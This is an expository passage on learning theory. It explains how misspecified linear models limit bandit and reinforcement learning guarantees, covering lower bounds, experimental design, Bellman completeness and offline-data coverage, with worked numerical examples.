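Suppose that one of the K actions has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. Without features, the learner can only try actions until it finds the one with reward 1. If each action is equally likely to be that one, the search takes (K+1)/2 queries on average in any order, which is about 500,000 for a million actions.

Lattimore and colleagues show that features may not help at all, even if a linear function of them predicts every reward to within ε. Their argument simplifies a construction that Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang devised earlier in 2019 for proofs about MDPs.

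1. Give each action a feature vector of length 1, chosen so that the inner product of any two of these vectors lies between −ε and ε. The vectors are then nearly at right angles to one another.
2. Suppose that action i pays, and use its own feature vector aᵢ as the coefficient vector θ. The linear prediction for action j is then aⱼ·aᵢ.
3. For the paying action this prediction is exactly 1, which is correct. For every other action it lies between −ε and ε, and the true reward is 0. The uniform error is therefore at most ε.
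4. The same features work whichever action pays, so they contain no information about which one it is.

The first step is possible because a space with d dimensions can hold vastly more than d vectors that are nearly at right angles, though only d at exact right angles. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result in geometry, implies that K nearly perpendicular vectors exist once d is at least 8 ln(K)/ε². For ε = 0.1 and a million actions, d is about 11,000. Random directions often work, since two random unit vectors in 11,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of only about 0.01.

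A learner with these 11,000 features still needs about 500,000 queries on average, even though some linear function of the features predicts every action's reward to within 0.1. Regression doesn't help, because until the learner finds the action with a nonzero reward, it has seen only zero rewards, and the feature vector of each untried action is a possible θ that fits them all to within 0.1.

Here the learner fails because it can't tell which model is right without trying about half of the actions. The failures in the simulations had other causes, which are absent here. The suboptimality gap is 1, or ten times ε, so the best linear model easily ranks the rewarding action first, and following that model would give zero regret. The learner also isn't collecting skewed data.

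The number of queries depends heavily on how much loss the learner will accept. If it wants an action less than δ worse than the best, Lattimore and colleagues show that some set of features forces it to make at least

½ · exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

queries on average, provided that there are enough actions. With 1,000 features, this works out as follows.

| Loss the learner will accept (δ) | Queries it needs in the worst case, at least |
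|---|---|
| 2ε | 18 trillion |
| 3ε | 530,000 |
| 5ε | 74 |
| 10ε | 2 |

Once δ reaches ε√d, the exponent is about 1/8, so the bound no longer rules anything out. A learner that tolerates a loss of that order might therefore need only a small number of queries.

### Choosing which actions to query

The news example illustrates this if we treat the three ages of article A's readers as three actions, two of which the learner may query. If it queries 20 and 40, the line it fits predicts 10% at age 60, 6 points above the true 4%. The best line is off by 1.5 points in opposite directions at 20 and 40, and extending the fitted line to 60 turns these errors into an error of 4.5 points. The best line's error at 60 adds the other 1.5 points.

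If the learner queries 20 and 60 instead, its line predicts 3% at age 40, which is 3 points too low. The largest error is half what it was before, although the model class, the uniform error and the number of queries are the same. A line drawn through two points can magnify the errors at those points only outside the interval between them.

Experimental design is the statistical problem of choosing where to measure. A design ρ assigns a share ρ(a) of the measurements to each action a, and these shares define a matrix G = Σ ρ(a)aaᵀ. The value b·G⁻¹b measures the uncertainty of the prediction for an action b. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, for any set of actions that spans the d dimensions, the best design makes the maximum of b·G⁻¹b over all actions b exactly d. Lattimore and colleagues use a slightly worse design that keeps this maximum to at most 2d but needs only about 4d log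 log d + 16 different actions.

Their learner queries each of these actions once, fits θ̂ by least squares with the weights ρ(a), and names the action with the highest prediction. To see why this works, write the true reward of action a as a·θ + mₐ, where the discrepancy mₐ is at most ε in size. Substituting this into the least-squares formula gives, for any action b,

b·θ̂ − b·θ = Σ ρ(a) · mₐ · (b·G⁻¹a).

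The right side is at most ε times the weighted average of |b·G⁻¹a|. An average can't exceed the square root of the average square, and here the average square equals b·G⁻¹b, which is at most 2d. The discrepancies therefore shift each prediction by at most ε√(2d). The true reward of b can differ from b·θ by another ε, so every prediction is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth. The chosen action may be overestimated by that much and the best action underestimated by as much, so the loss is at most

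2ε(1 + √(2d)).

With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the learner makes about 49 queries and loses at most about 0.11, whether it has a thousand actions or a billion. But it must examine every action's features to compute the design, which takes on the order of Kd² steps. For the needle problem with 11,000 features and ε = 0.1, the same formula gives a loss of up to 30. No action in that problem can lose more than 1, so the guarantee adds no information and the two results don't conflict.

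### Why prediction doesn't pay the same price

Ordinary supervised learning has no factor of √d. Lattimore and colleagues point out that least squares with n random examples has a mean squared error of order d/n + ε² on new examples from the same distribution. With enough data the first term becomes negligible, and the typical error is about ε however many features there are.

Least squares minimises the average squared error, and the best linear function has an average squared error of at most ε². The fitted function can still be far off on rare examples, because they hardly affect the average. But a bandit learner picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so a single large overestimate among a million actions can determine its choice, and a single large underestimate can make it miss the best action.

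In the needle problem, a model that predicts 0 for all million actions is wrong about only one of them. Its root mean squared error is 0.001, a hundred times smaller than ε. That is excellent by the standards of supervised learning, but the model does not help at all to find the rewarded action.

In *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, Maran and Szepesvári (2026) point out that a more complex model can lead to worse decisions even with unlimited data, so overfitting isn't the cause. Extra features reduce ε, but ε√d still increases if ε falls more slowly than √d grows.

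### From queries to regret

When rewards are noisy, the learner has to repeat its measurements, and every measurement of a poor action reduces the total reward. Lattimore and colleagues handle this with phased elimination, which starts with all actions as candidates and a budget m roughly equal to the size of the design. It then repeats five steps.

1. It computes a near-optimal design for the actions still in play.
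2. It plays the actions in the design in proportion to their shares, about m times in total.
3. It fits θ̂ to the rewards from this phase alone.
4. It drops every action whose predicted reward is more than 4√((d/m) log(KT)) below the highest prediction.
5. It doubles m.

If the average rewards differ by at most 1, the regret over T rounds is at most a constant times

√(dT log(KT)) + εT√d log T.

The first term is the regret due to noise, which a learner also incurs when the rewards are exactly linear. The second is the regret due to misspecification, and grows in proportion to T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term exceeds the first after about 1/ε² rounds, whatever d is. For ε = 0.01 that is only 10,000 rounds, so on a busy website misspecification accounts for nearly all of the regret the bound allows.

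The second term has a factor of log T because there are about log T phases, and each may drop the best remaining action and keep one that is worse by about ε√d. A learner that knows ε can avoid this factor by using a wider threshold in step 4.

This guarantee limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. In the two-armed example with rewards −1 and −0.5, phased elimination settles on the worse arm, as LinUCB does. The optimal design puts every play on the second arm, and the learner then drops that arm because the fitted model predicts a higher reward for the first. The learner then loses 0.5 per round. The uniform error is also 0.5, so the guarantee for the optimal design allows a loss of up to 2.

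The matching lower bound uses the needle problem again, with the prize scaled so that the uniform error is ε. For some sets of features, every algorithm has regret of at least

ε · min(T, (K − 1)/2) · √((d − 1)/(8 ln K))

on some problem. If K is comparable to T, this is the upper bound's second term apart from logarithms and constants. Those can be large in practice. With 1,000 features and a million actions, the lower bound is about 3ε per round, while ε√d is about 32ε, and the upper bound multiplies that by log T and a constant. With 10 features the lower bound is only 0.3ε per round. The lower bound also matters less when there are few actions, since a learner choosing among 20 articles can ignore the features and try them all.

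Phased elimination needs a fixed set of actions because it plans a whole phase in advance. LinUCB allows the actions to change from round to round, but it can lose far more than ε√d. Lattimore and colleagues show this in an example with two features and no noise. In the first half of the rounds, only one action is available at a time, and its features alternate between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The true coefficients are (0.5, −0.5), but a discrepancy of −ε on the first action and +ε on the second reverses the sign of both rewards. LinUCB therefore learns coefficients close to (−0.5, 0.5).

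In the second half, the learner chooses between an action with features (2, 1), worth 0.5, and one with features (0, 0), worth 0. After enough earlier rounds, LinUCB confidently predicts a reward of about −0.5 for the first action, so it always chooses the second. It learns nothing more from that choice because the features are all zero. It loses 0.5 per round however small ε is, because when features are tiny, a tiny error in the reward causes a large error in the estimated coefficients.

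The remedy is to add a further bonus to each action's score, equal to the most that past discrepancies could have shifted the action's predicted reward. Regret is then of order d√T log T + εT√(d log T). The learner must know ε to compute this bonus, and in 2019 Lattimore and colleagues knew of no algorithm with a similar bound that could work without knowing ε.

### When a small error means the features are informative

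An older line of work had seemed to show that a good linear approximation is enough. It used the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 to measure how many times a new action's reward can surprise a learner. A new action is informative if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the actions tried so far but clearly disagree on the new one, because earlier observations then didn't settle its reward. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action is informative, at a given level of accuracy. For linear functions it is d, up to a logarithmic factor. For the class of needle functions it is roughly K, since each untried action could still be the one with the reward.

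Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, adapted this argument to misspecified linear models. Their learner keeps every coefficient vector whose squared errors on the t observations so far add up to at most ε²t, and queries the action on which these vectors disagree most. They prove that within 3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)) queries, it finds an action that loses at most

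2ε(1 + √(3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)))).

With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the method based on the eluder dimension needs about 207 queries and may lose up to 0.31, so its guarantee is weaker than the design-based method's. But the eluder dimension also applies to nonlinear classes. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) uses it to bound the learner's uncertainty in bandits with a misspecified reward class.

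Van Roy and Dong reconcile the two lines of work by showing that the needle construction applies when ε√d is large and their own theorem when it is small. The construction requires ε√d to be at least √(8 ln K), or about 10.5 for a million actions. Their theorem guarantees a loss of at most 1/4 if ε√d is at most 1/100. They chose 1/100 for simplicity, and the design-based bound gives the same guarantee up to nearly 0.09. Neither result resolves the range between 0.09 and 10.5 for a million actions.

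Anyone can construct the features in the needle problem without knowing anything about the rewards. The condition ε√d ≥ √(8 ln K) therefore describes how accurate uninformative features can be when there are enough of them. With a million actions and about 11,000 such features, an error of 0.1 is no evidence that the features are related to the rewards. An error of 0.01 with only 10 features is much better evidence, because random features would not be expected to fit an unknown needle that closely. To judge a linear model for a bandit, we therefore need to know its number of features as well as its error.

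### Whether sparsity removes the factor

In many problems only a few features matter, but the learner doesn't know which ones. If only s of the d coefficients are non-zero, we might hope to replace √d with √s or remove it entirely. Lattimore and colleagues were "only modestly optimistic" about this. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, showed that it is possible, but that it takes a large number of queries.

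Their first algorithm builds candidate models from every set of s features, using a fine grid of coefficient values for each set. It looks for an action on which two candidates' predictions clearly differ, queries it, and discards a model whose prediction doesn't fit the result. The surviving model is within 4ε of the truth everywhere, so the action it predicts to be best loses at most 8ε. Their second algorithm replaces the grid with an optimal design for each set of features, which takes fewer queries but gives a loss of order ε√s. The table compares these methods for 1,000 features, two of which matter, and ε = 0.01.

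| Method | Queries, at most about | Guaranteed loss, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One design for all 1,000 features | 7,700 | 0.91 |
| A design for every pair of features | 7.5 million | 0.18 |
| A grid of models for every pair of features | 80 billion | 0.08 |

For fixed s, the number of queries is polynomial in d and 1/ε, a big theoretical improvement over a number exponential in d. In practice, a learner with fewer than 80 billion actions would do better to try every action.

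Dong and Yang also prove that much of this query count is unavoidable. When s is a small enough fraction of d, guaranteeing a loss of at most Δ can require a number of queries exponential in sε/Δ. The learner can avoid this exponential growth by accepting a loss of order sε, which one of their algorithms achieves with about s² queries if ln K is at most ε²s⁴. With a million actions and ε = 0.01, this condition requires at least 20 relevant features. A loss of order sε improves on ε√d only if s is below √d, so with 20 relevant features the method helps only when there are more than 400 features in total.

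### Identifying the best actions, and contexts that depend on the past

In drug discovery, a company screening compounds cares more about ending with a correct list of promising candidates than about the reward it collects during the tests. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, study a learner that must find every action within a fixed tolerance of the best. Misspecification matters most for actions near the cut-off. Their guarantee holds only if every action is more than 2ε√d from the cut-off, where ε is the uniform error rather than the tolerance in the title. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that distance is 0.063. If the nearest action is 0.1 from the cut-off, only 0.037 of that distance is usable, and the leading term of the bound on the number of samples is about seven times what it would be for exactly linear rewards.

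They also argue that linear structure doesn't help a learner that has no upper limit on ε. Phased elimination can work without knowing ε because its regret bound allows it to end up with an action that is ε√d worse than the best. A learner that has to certify a complete and correct list can't make that allowance unless it knows how large the error could be.

A learner can also choose how many features to use. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) studies this choice for best-arm identification, where adding features makes the linear part of the model more accurate but gives the learner more to estimate. Once the error is below half the smallest suboptimality gap, the problem's measure of difficulty is the same as for a linear bandit without misspecification. This is again the condition Δ > 2ε, under which the best linear model ranks the best action first.

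Changing contexts were the other obstacle, since phased elimination needs a fixed set of actions. Earlier work had shown how to reduce the problem to a fixed set when contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, extend this to contexts that depend on the previous context but not on the learner's actions. For each coefficient vector θ, they average the features of the actions that a greedy learner with that θ would take. These averages form a fixed set of artificial actions. Phased elimination chooses among them, and the learner plays the greedy action for the corresponding θ in the current context.

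Each round's reward reflects that round's context, not the average context, so they also delay the feedback until the influence of past contexts has faded. The remaining bias is a small misspecification, which phased elimination can tolerate. They know the model is slightly wrong and justify using it with a theorem about misspecified models. If the influence of past contexts fades fast enough, regret is of order d√(T log T) + εT√d log T, and the learner doesn't need to know ε.

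The researchers tested the method on recordings from microphones spread over about 10,000 square metres, made while a vehicle drove through the area for about 20 minutes. At each step the learner chose a subset of the microphones, and its reward depended on how close they were to the vehicle. This reward was not linear in the features that the researchers had trained a network to produce. Their algorithms had higher regret than LinUCB at first but lower regret in the end. The run was longer than the recording, so they replayed the data in a loop. The test also covered only one site, which is weak evidence about others.

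### Worst cases and typical ones

The lower bounds show that no algorithm using a reasonable number of queries can guarantee much better than ε√d for every set of features. A stronger guarantee needs a further assumption about the features, the errors or the number of actions. But the bounds don't show how often real problems resemble the needle problem. Hard features are easy to generate at random, so they are not rare among all possible features. People who build a recommender don't draw features at random, though. They choose features, such as a reader's age, that they expect to matter.

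The upper bound is also pessimistic about the errors, because its proof lets the discrepancy at each queried action have whichever sign most harms the prediction. If the signs are instead random and the design gives its N actions equal weight, the discrepancies partly cancel, and their typical effect on a given prediction is at most ε√(2d/N). For d = 10 and N = 49, this is 0.64ε, compared with 4.5ε in the worst case. Querying more actions would reduce this effect further, but need not help in the worst case.

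The same change of assumption affects which actions a learner should query. *Subdata Selection for Measurement-Constrained Linear Regression under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies regression when only some of the outcomes can be measured. It fixes the overall size of the misspecification but makes its direction random, then looks for the design with the smallest average prediction loss. That design satisfies a form of A-optimality, a criterion based on average variance, whereas the Kiefer–Wolfowitz design minimises the largest variance. But the random direction is also an assumption, and the errors from fitting a line to a curve usually have a regular pattern. The line for article A, for example, is too high at both ends and too low in the middle.

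We can sometimes calculate how much a problem's features magnify errors, rather than guess whether the problem is typical. Lattimore and colleagues define a factor λ that measures this. If a linear function stays between −1 and 1 at the queried actions, λ is the largest absolute value it can reach at any other action, when the queries are chosen to make that value as small as possible. For the three ages, the value is 3 if the learner queries 20 and 40 but only 1 if it queries 20 and 60, so λ is 1. They prove that the smallest error a learner can guarantee for all its predictions is between ε(1 + λ) and ε(1 + 2λ). For features like these, λ can be far below √d.

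Maran and Szepesvári apply a similar idea to kernel methods, which predict the reward at one point from the rewards at similar points. These methods can use infinitely many features, so an "effective dimension" replaces d. Earlier guarantees multiplied ε by the square root of this dimension. For a large class of smooth kernels and a learner that works from a fixed dataset, they prove that the factor multiplying ε grows only logarithmically or as a power of a logarithm.

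They remove the square-root factor under similar conditions for a learner that chooses its own data, so misspecification adds regret of order εT, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm divides the space into smaller regions as data accumulate and fits each region separately, so that errors in one region don't distort predictions in another. But they also construct a kernel for which the factor with a fixed dataset is as large as the square root of the effective dimension. A low effective dimension therefore doesn't rule out the worst case, which also depends on how regularly the kernel's weights decline from one feature to the next.

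## Worst-case proofs for decisions in sequence

In a bandit, the reward that follows an action is a noisy measurement of that action's value. In an MDP, the reward usually reflects only part of the value Q⋆(s, a), which also includes everything the best policy would earn afterwards. A learner that hasn't yet found the best policy can't observe those later rewards. So an exactly linear model, which makes a bandit easy, doesn't always make an MDP easy.

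### What a good value function guarantees

Many MDPs have no fixed end, so theorists discount later rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ) under any policy, which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an earlier result by Bertsekas. They proved that if an estimate is within ε of Q⋆ for every state and action, the greedy policy for that estimate loses at most

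2ε/(1−γ).

To prove the bound, let L be the most the greedy policy can lose from any state. In that state, the greedy action's estimated value is at least as high as the best action's, and both estimates are off by at most ε, so choosing the greedy action loses at most 2ε in true value. From the next state onwards, the policy loses at most L again, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2ε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

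With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the greedy policy loses at most 2 out of a possible 100. A problem with a single state can reach this limit. Suppose it has two actions, and one gives 0.02 less reward than the other. Their values under Q⋆ differ by 0.02, so errors of 0.01 in opposite directions make them look equal. A learner that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 0.02 at every step, or 2 in total.

Singh and Yee warn that a policy with a small discounted loss may still be far from success. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 20 steps away and γ is 0.8, the discounted value of reaching the goal is about 0.012, so a policy that never reaches it loses only that much.

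The bound is also hard to apply, because computing ε requires Q⋆. A learner can instead recalculate each estimate from the rewards and the estimates one step later, and record the largest change, δ. Then ε is at most δ/(1−γ). But for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this shows only that ε is at most 1, and the original bound then allows a loss of 200, twice as much as any policy could lose.

Singh and Yee point out a larger gap in their result. It applies once the learner has a good approximation, and they don't address how the learner would get one.

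### One rewarding path through a known tree

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that finding a good policy can take exponentially many attempts, even when the features are good and the learner knows exactly where each action leads.

The problem is a binary tree with H levels of states. The learner starts at the top and goes left or right at each level until it reaches the bottom. One of the 2^(H−1) bottom states gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. The learner knows everything about the tree except which state gives the reward. For H = 20, the reward could be in any of 524,288 states.

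The features are the nearly perpendicular vectors of the needle problem, with one vector for each state. A state's vector goes in the first half of the feature list for a left turn and in the second half for a right turn. At each level, Q⋆ is 1 for the single turn that stays on the rewarding path and 0 for every other state and turn. If the learner used that turn's feature vector as the coefficients for the level, its predictions would be within a small uniform error of Q⋆. A similar choice approximates the value function of every other policy equally well.

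Du and colleagues prove that exponentially many episodes can be necessary once the uniform error is of order √(H/d). If we ignore constants, this error is 0.1 for H = 20 and d = 2,000. With the constants in their proof, the result holds for an error of about 0.33 with 2,000 features, or 0.1 with about 22,000 features. In either case, an algorithm that finds a good policy with probability 0.9 needs at least 472,000 episodes on some tree.

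This doesn't contradict Singh and Yee. On the rewarding path, the best linear model predicts 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one, so a greedy policy that used it would collect the reward every time. But the learner can't identify that model until it finds the reward by chance.

A bandit with two actions is easy whatever its features, but in the tree, 19 successive choices between two actions lead to over half a million possible outcomes. A learner in an MDP can therefore face a needle-in-a-haystack problem even when each state has only two actions.

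Du and colleagues also studied other kinds of realizability. In one version, the optimal policy is exactly linear in a single feature, which is +1 for left and −1 for right. Only one state per level matters, so an optimal policy can turn the same way in every state of a level, and the sign of that level's coefficient gives the direction. The class contains an optimal policy for every possible tree, so the learner still has to search for the one that fits its own tree. A single expert demonstration would end the search by showing the path.

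In another version, a linear model approximates each transition probability and reward. The result depends heavily on how we measure the error. Efficient algorithms exist if the errors for each state and action have a small sum. A small limit on each individual error doesn't guarantee this, because with a million possible next states, errors of 0.1 in each probability can add up to far more than the total probability of 1.

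Du and colleagues argue that their examples are not pathological, because almost any choice of random features makes the tree hard. But as in the needle problem, random features contain no information about the reward. The tree is also extreme because it gives no reward before the last step, and nothing about a final state helps predict the rewards of its neighbours. In chess, by contrast, similar positions often have similar values.

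### When the value function is exactly linear

The tree would no longer be hard if the features were exact. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that if Q⋆ is exactly linear and the problem is deterministic, a learner can keep its suboptimal choices to at most d over any number of episodes. Du and colleagues left open whether exact linearity is also enough in problems with randomness.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) shows that linear realizability of the optimal action-value function is not enough for efficient planning. Even with a simulator that returns a sampled reward and next state for any state and action the learner chooses, the learner may need a number of queries that is exponential in the feature dimension d or the horizon H.

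Weisz and colleagues construct a game in which one secret action is the best choice in every state. Taking it earns a reward and ends the game. Repeating an earlier action ends the game with no reward. Any other action leads to a new state and gives no reward until the last step, where it gives a reward of 1 with very small probability. They set the rewards and features so that Q⋆ is exactly linear everywhere.

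At the first step, the secret action is at least 1/4 better than any alternative, but this advantage shrinks by a constant factor at every step and is exponentially small by the last. There are exponentially many actions, so trying them all to find the secret one is impractical. Nearly all the rewards at the last step are 0, so they give little information about the coefficients. The other actions' values at earlier steps would be informative, but each depends on playing the secret action next.

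For problems with 50 steps, about 2,650 features and a billion actions, the constants in their proof imply that an ordinary action at the last step yields a reward at most once in 1.9 billion queries. A learner that picks the right first action at least 72% of the time on every such problem needs at least 70 million queries on average in the worst case.

This argument depends on the number of actions, since a learner with 20 actions would soon try the secret one. Short problems are also manageable. Weisz and colleagues show that least-squares value iteration, a standard method, succeeds with a number of queries that grows like d^(H+1), which is d³ for two steps but d²¹ for twenty.

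That construction is hard because of a tiny difference at the last step. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) rules out such differences by requiring every suboptimal action to be worse than the best by at least a fixed amount, 1/24 in its example. This makes the problem easy if the learner has a simulator, but it can still take exponentially many episodes if the learner can only play each one from the start.

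Their example again has a secret action, but now the game usually ends before the learner can identify it. Each ordinary action ends the game with probability at least 1/2, and only the rewards at the last step depend on which action is the secret one. With H = 20, an episode of ordinary actions reaches the last step with probability at most 1 in 524,288. A simulator lets the learner go directly to the last step, where the rewards are exactly linear and roughly d queries are enough to solve for the coefficients.

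| What holds for Q⋆ | Learner with a simulator | Learner that only plays episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear up to an error of order √(H/d) | exponential | exponential |
| Exactly linear | exponential | exponential |
| Exactly linear, with a constant gap | polynomial | exponential |
| Exactly linear, with no randomness | polynomial | polynomial |

The entries give the worst-case number of samples. The third row is the most surprising given the bandit result, where a gap above 2ε means that the best model ranks the best action first. Here ε is zero and the gap is large, so the right model would again make every decision correctly. But Wang and colleagues could restore efficient learning only by adding a condition, such as low variance in the outcomes or a limit on how extreme the features can be.

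### Why theorists add Bellman completeness

Most algorithms with good guarantees assume Bellman completeness as well as realizability, so that every target they have to fit is itself in the class. If the estimate for the next step is a function f, the target for the current step is

reward of (s, a) + γ × (expected value of the highest f(s′, a′) over actions a′ in the next state s′).

A two-state example, like the one Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1996, shows what can happen without it. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. The learner estimates the value of state 1 as θ and the value of state 2 as 2θ. This class contains the true values, at θ = 0.

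Suppose the learner starts with θ = 1 and γ is 0.99. Both states lead to state 2, so each has the target 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. No θ fits two equal targets, and least squares gives θ = 1.188. Each repetition multiplies θ by 1.188 again. After 20 rounds the estimates are 31 times as large as at the start, even though the learner knows the rewards and transitions perfectly and its class contains the correct answer.

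The same example shows how enlarging a class can do harm. A class that contains only the zero function satisfies completeness, because a next-step estimate of zero gives a target of zero, and the learner is right. Suppose we add one function, with values 1 and 2. Its target is 1.98 for both states, which is not in the class, so completeness fails. The closest member is the added function itself, so a learner that starts there stays there. If we add enough functions that the learner can give each state any value, completeness holds again and the estimates shrink towards 0.

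Completeness is an awkward assumption because adding features to the class can break it. A designer who doubts that the class is rich enough can add features without making realizability less true. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call completeness widely used but substantially more restrictive than realizability. When it holds, the class can express the target of each fit, which removes one cause of growing errors.

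### Guarantees that allow some error

Completeness can also hold approximately. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance from a target that the class can generate to the closest member of the class. It is zero if completeness holds exactly.

Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, designed an algorithm called ELEANOR for linear classes with a small error of this kind, I. With d features at every step, its regret over M episodes is at most of order

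Hd√M + H√d · I · M,

up to logarithmic factors. For H = 20, d = 10 and I = 0.001, the second term comes to about 0.06 per episode, on a scale where values lie between −1 and 1. The factor √d is the same as in bandits, and Zanette and colleagues prove that the bound can't be improved by more than constants and logarithms.

Like LinUCB, ELEANOR is optimistic, but it can't simply add a bonus to each action's estimated value. The bonus would make the estimate non-linear, and a low inherent Bellman error guarantees nothing about the targets of non-linear functions. ELEANOR therefore chooses the coefficients for all H steps together, searching for the combination that gives the highest estimated value from the starting state. Zanette and colleagues know of no efficient way to do this search, so the bound shows that the data contain enough information but doesn't provide a practical algorithm. ELEANOR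 also requires the value of I in advance. When H = 1, the search is easy and the algorithm reduces to LinUCB with wider confidence sets.

A different assumption is that the value function of every policy, not only the best one, is within ε of linear. Neither this condition nor a zero inherent Bellman error implies the other. Lattimore and colleagues make this assumption for a learner with a simulator. Their method, approximate policy iteration, repeats four steps.

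1. It takes a small set of state–action pairs, chosen once by the same kind of experimental design as in bandits.
2. It runs the simulator many times from each pair, following the current policy, and averages the total rewards.
3. It extends these averages to all other pairs by least squares.
4. It makes the greedy policy for the fitted values its new policy.

The second step avoids the difficulty in Weisz and colleagues' construction because the learner measures the value of a policy it already has, which doesn't depend on what the best policy would do next. The final policy loses at most a constant times ε√d/(1−γ)², however many states there are.

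This guarantee is much weaker than Singh and Yee's. With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the expression is 316, but no policy can lose more than 100. With γ = 0.9, it is about 3.2, where the maximum loss is 10, and the simulator must supply about a billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The tree shows why some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. Every policy's value function there is nearly linear, but ε√d is larger than the reward the learner is looking for.

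All of these measures use the largest error, even if it occurs in a state that no policy is likely to visit. Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a local error ζ, which averages the error over the states and actions that a policy visits and then takes the largest average over all policies. ζ can therefore be small even when the model is completely wrong in states that every policy rarely reaches. Li and Yang prove a regret bound of order (√M + Mζ) times a polynomial in H and the complexity of the class.

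Rare errors still raise ζ by more than their average suggests, because Li and Yang also limit the average fourth power of the error. If the model is off by 1 in states that some policy reaches once in 10,000 steps and exact elsewhere, the average error under that policy is 0.0001, but ζ has to be at least 0.1. Li and Yang's value-based algorithm also needs the class to approximate the target for every possible next-step value function, including those outside the class. This requirement is stronger than completeness, though it only has to hold approximately.

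Unlike ELEANOR, their method can work without being given ζ, the size of the error. It starts with a large guess for ζ and halves it in each stage, running more episodes each time. If the estimated value of its policy changes by more than an error of the guessed size could cause, the method treats the guess as too small and returns to an earlier policy.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

A hospital that wants to improve its treatment policy may have only past records to learn from. A learner with a fixed dataset can't test an action that looks promising, so its guarantees depend on what the data cover. The standard measure of coverage is concentrability, C, the largest factor by which any policy could visit a state-action pair more often than the pair appears in the data. If C is 16, a pair that makes up 1% of the data can make up at most 16% of any policy's visits.

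In 2019 Chen and Jiang conjectured that good coverage and realizability together are still not enough for sample-efficient learning. Foster and colleagues proved this with a problem that has two actions, C at most 16, and a class of just two functions, which between them include the value function of every policy. Any algorithm still needs at least order S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, so no fixed number of samples is enough for all S. The best action in this problem leads by a constant gap, so a large gap doesn't help either.

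Choosing between just two value functions can be hard for a learner. In ordinary regression, it could compare their predictions with the outcomes, but the data here contain single rewards and next states, not long-run values. Checking a value function against these data requires the average over next states, and a learner with far fewer samples than states hardly ever sees the same state twice.

The data in this problem include states that no policy can reach, a property Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. These states would be irrelevant to a learner that could interact with the environment. In a fixed dataset, they create misleading correlations with the states that matter, and the learner can't discard the unreachable states because it can't identify them.

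We might hope that data from real policies would be safe, since such data can't include unreachable states. Foster and colleagues have a second theorem for this case, in which the number of samples is at least of order

min( S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) ).

This is a serious obstacle only if coverage is fairly poor. The middle term is about a million when C = 640 but only 4 when C = 64. If completeness holds as well as concentrability, known algorithms need a number of samples that is polynomial in C and 1/(1−γ) and doesn't depend on S.

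Those results concern classes that contain the true value functions. If the class is slightly wrong, the dataset also affects which wrong function the learner picks. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, prove that least squares can multiply the squared model error by the density ratio, however much data there is. This ratio is the largest factor by which any case is more common in use than in the data.

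A numerical version of their construction uses a class of two functions. The first is 0.1 too low everywhere. The second is exactly right on 15/16 of the data and 0.39 too high on the remaining 1/16. The mean squared error is 0.0100 for the first function and 0.0095 for the second, so least squares picks the second. If the new policy then visits only the region where that function is wrong, the error is 0.39, even though the other function is never off by more than 0.1.

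Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares two functions only where their predictions differ by at least some threshold, such as three times the uniform error. It then picks the function with the best worst-case result across its comparisons with the others. In the example, the predictions differ by 0.49 in the bad region and by 0.1 elsewhere, so a threshold of 0.3 limits the comparison to the bad region, and the method picks the first function.

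With enough data, the squared error of this method is at most a constant times ε², whatever the density ratio. At that threshold the constant is 16, because the guarantee allows errors of up to 4ε, so the bound improves on the worst case for least squares only when the density ratio is above 16. The method also requires the uniform error to be small. If only the average error on the training data is small, the second function might be the only one in the class, and then no selection method can help.

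Amortila and colleagues use this regression to learn policies from fixed data, fitting the value function at each step, and show that under concentrability the model error no longer grows with C. This is consistent with the needle problem, in which no efficient learner can get close to an error of ε, because the number of samples the method needs grows in proportion to C. In a bandit with a million actions, C is at least a million, since even perfectly balanced data include each action only once in a million samples, while a policy can choose it every time. A learner with enough data for the method has therefore already tried most of the actions.

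## Guarantees that weaken in proportion to the model's error

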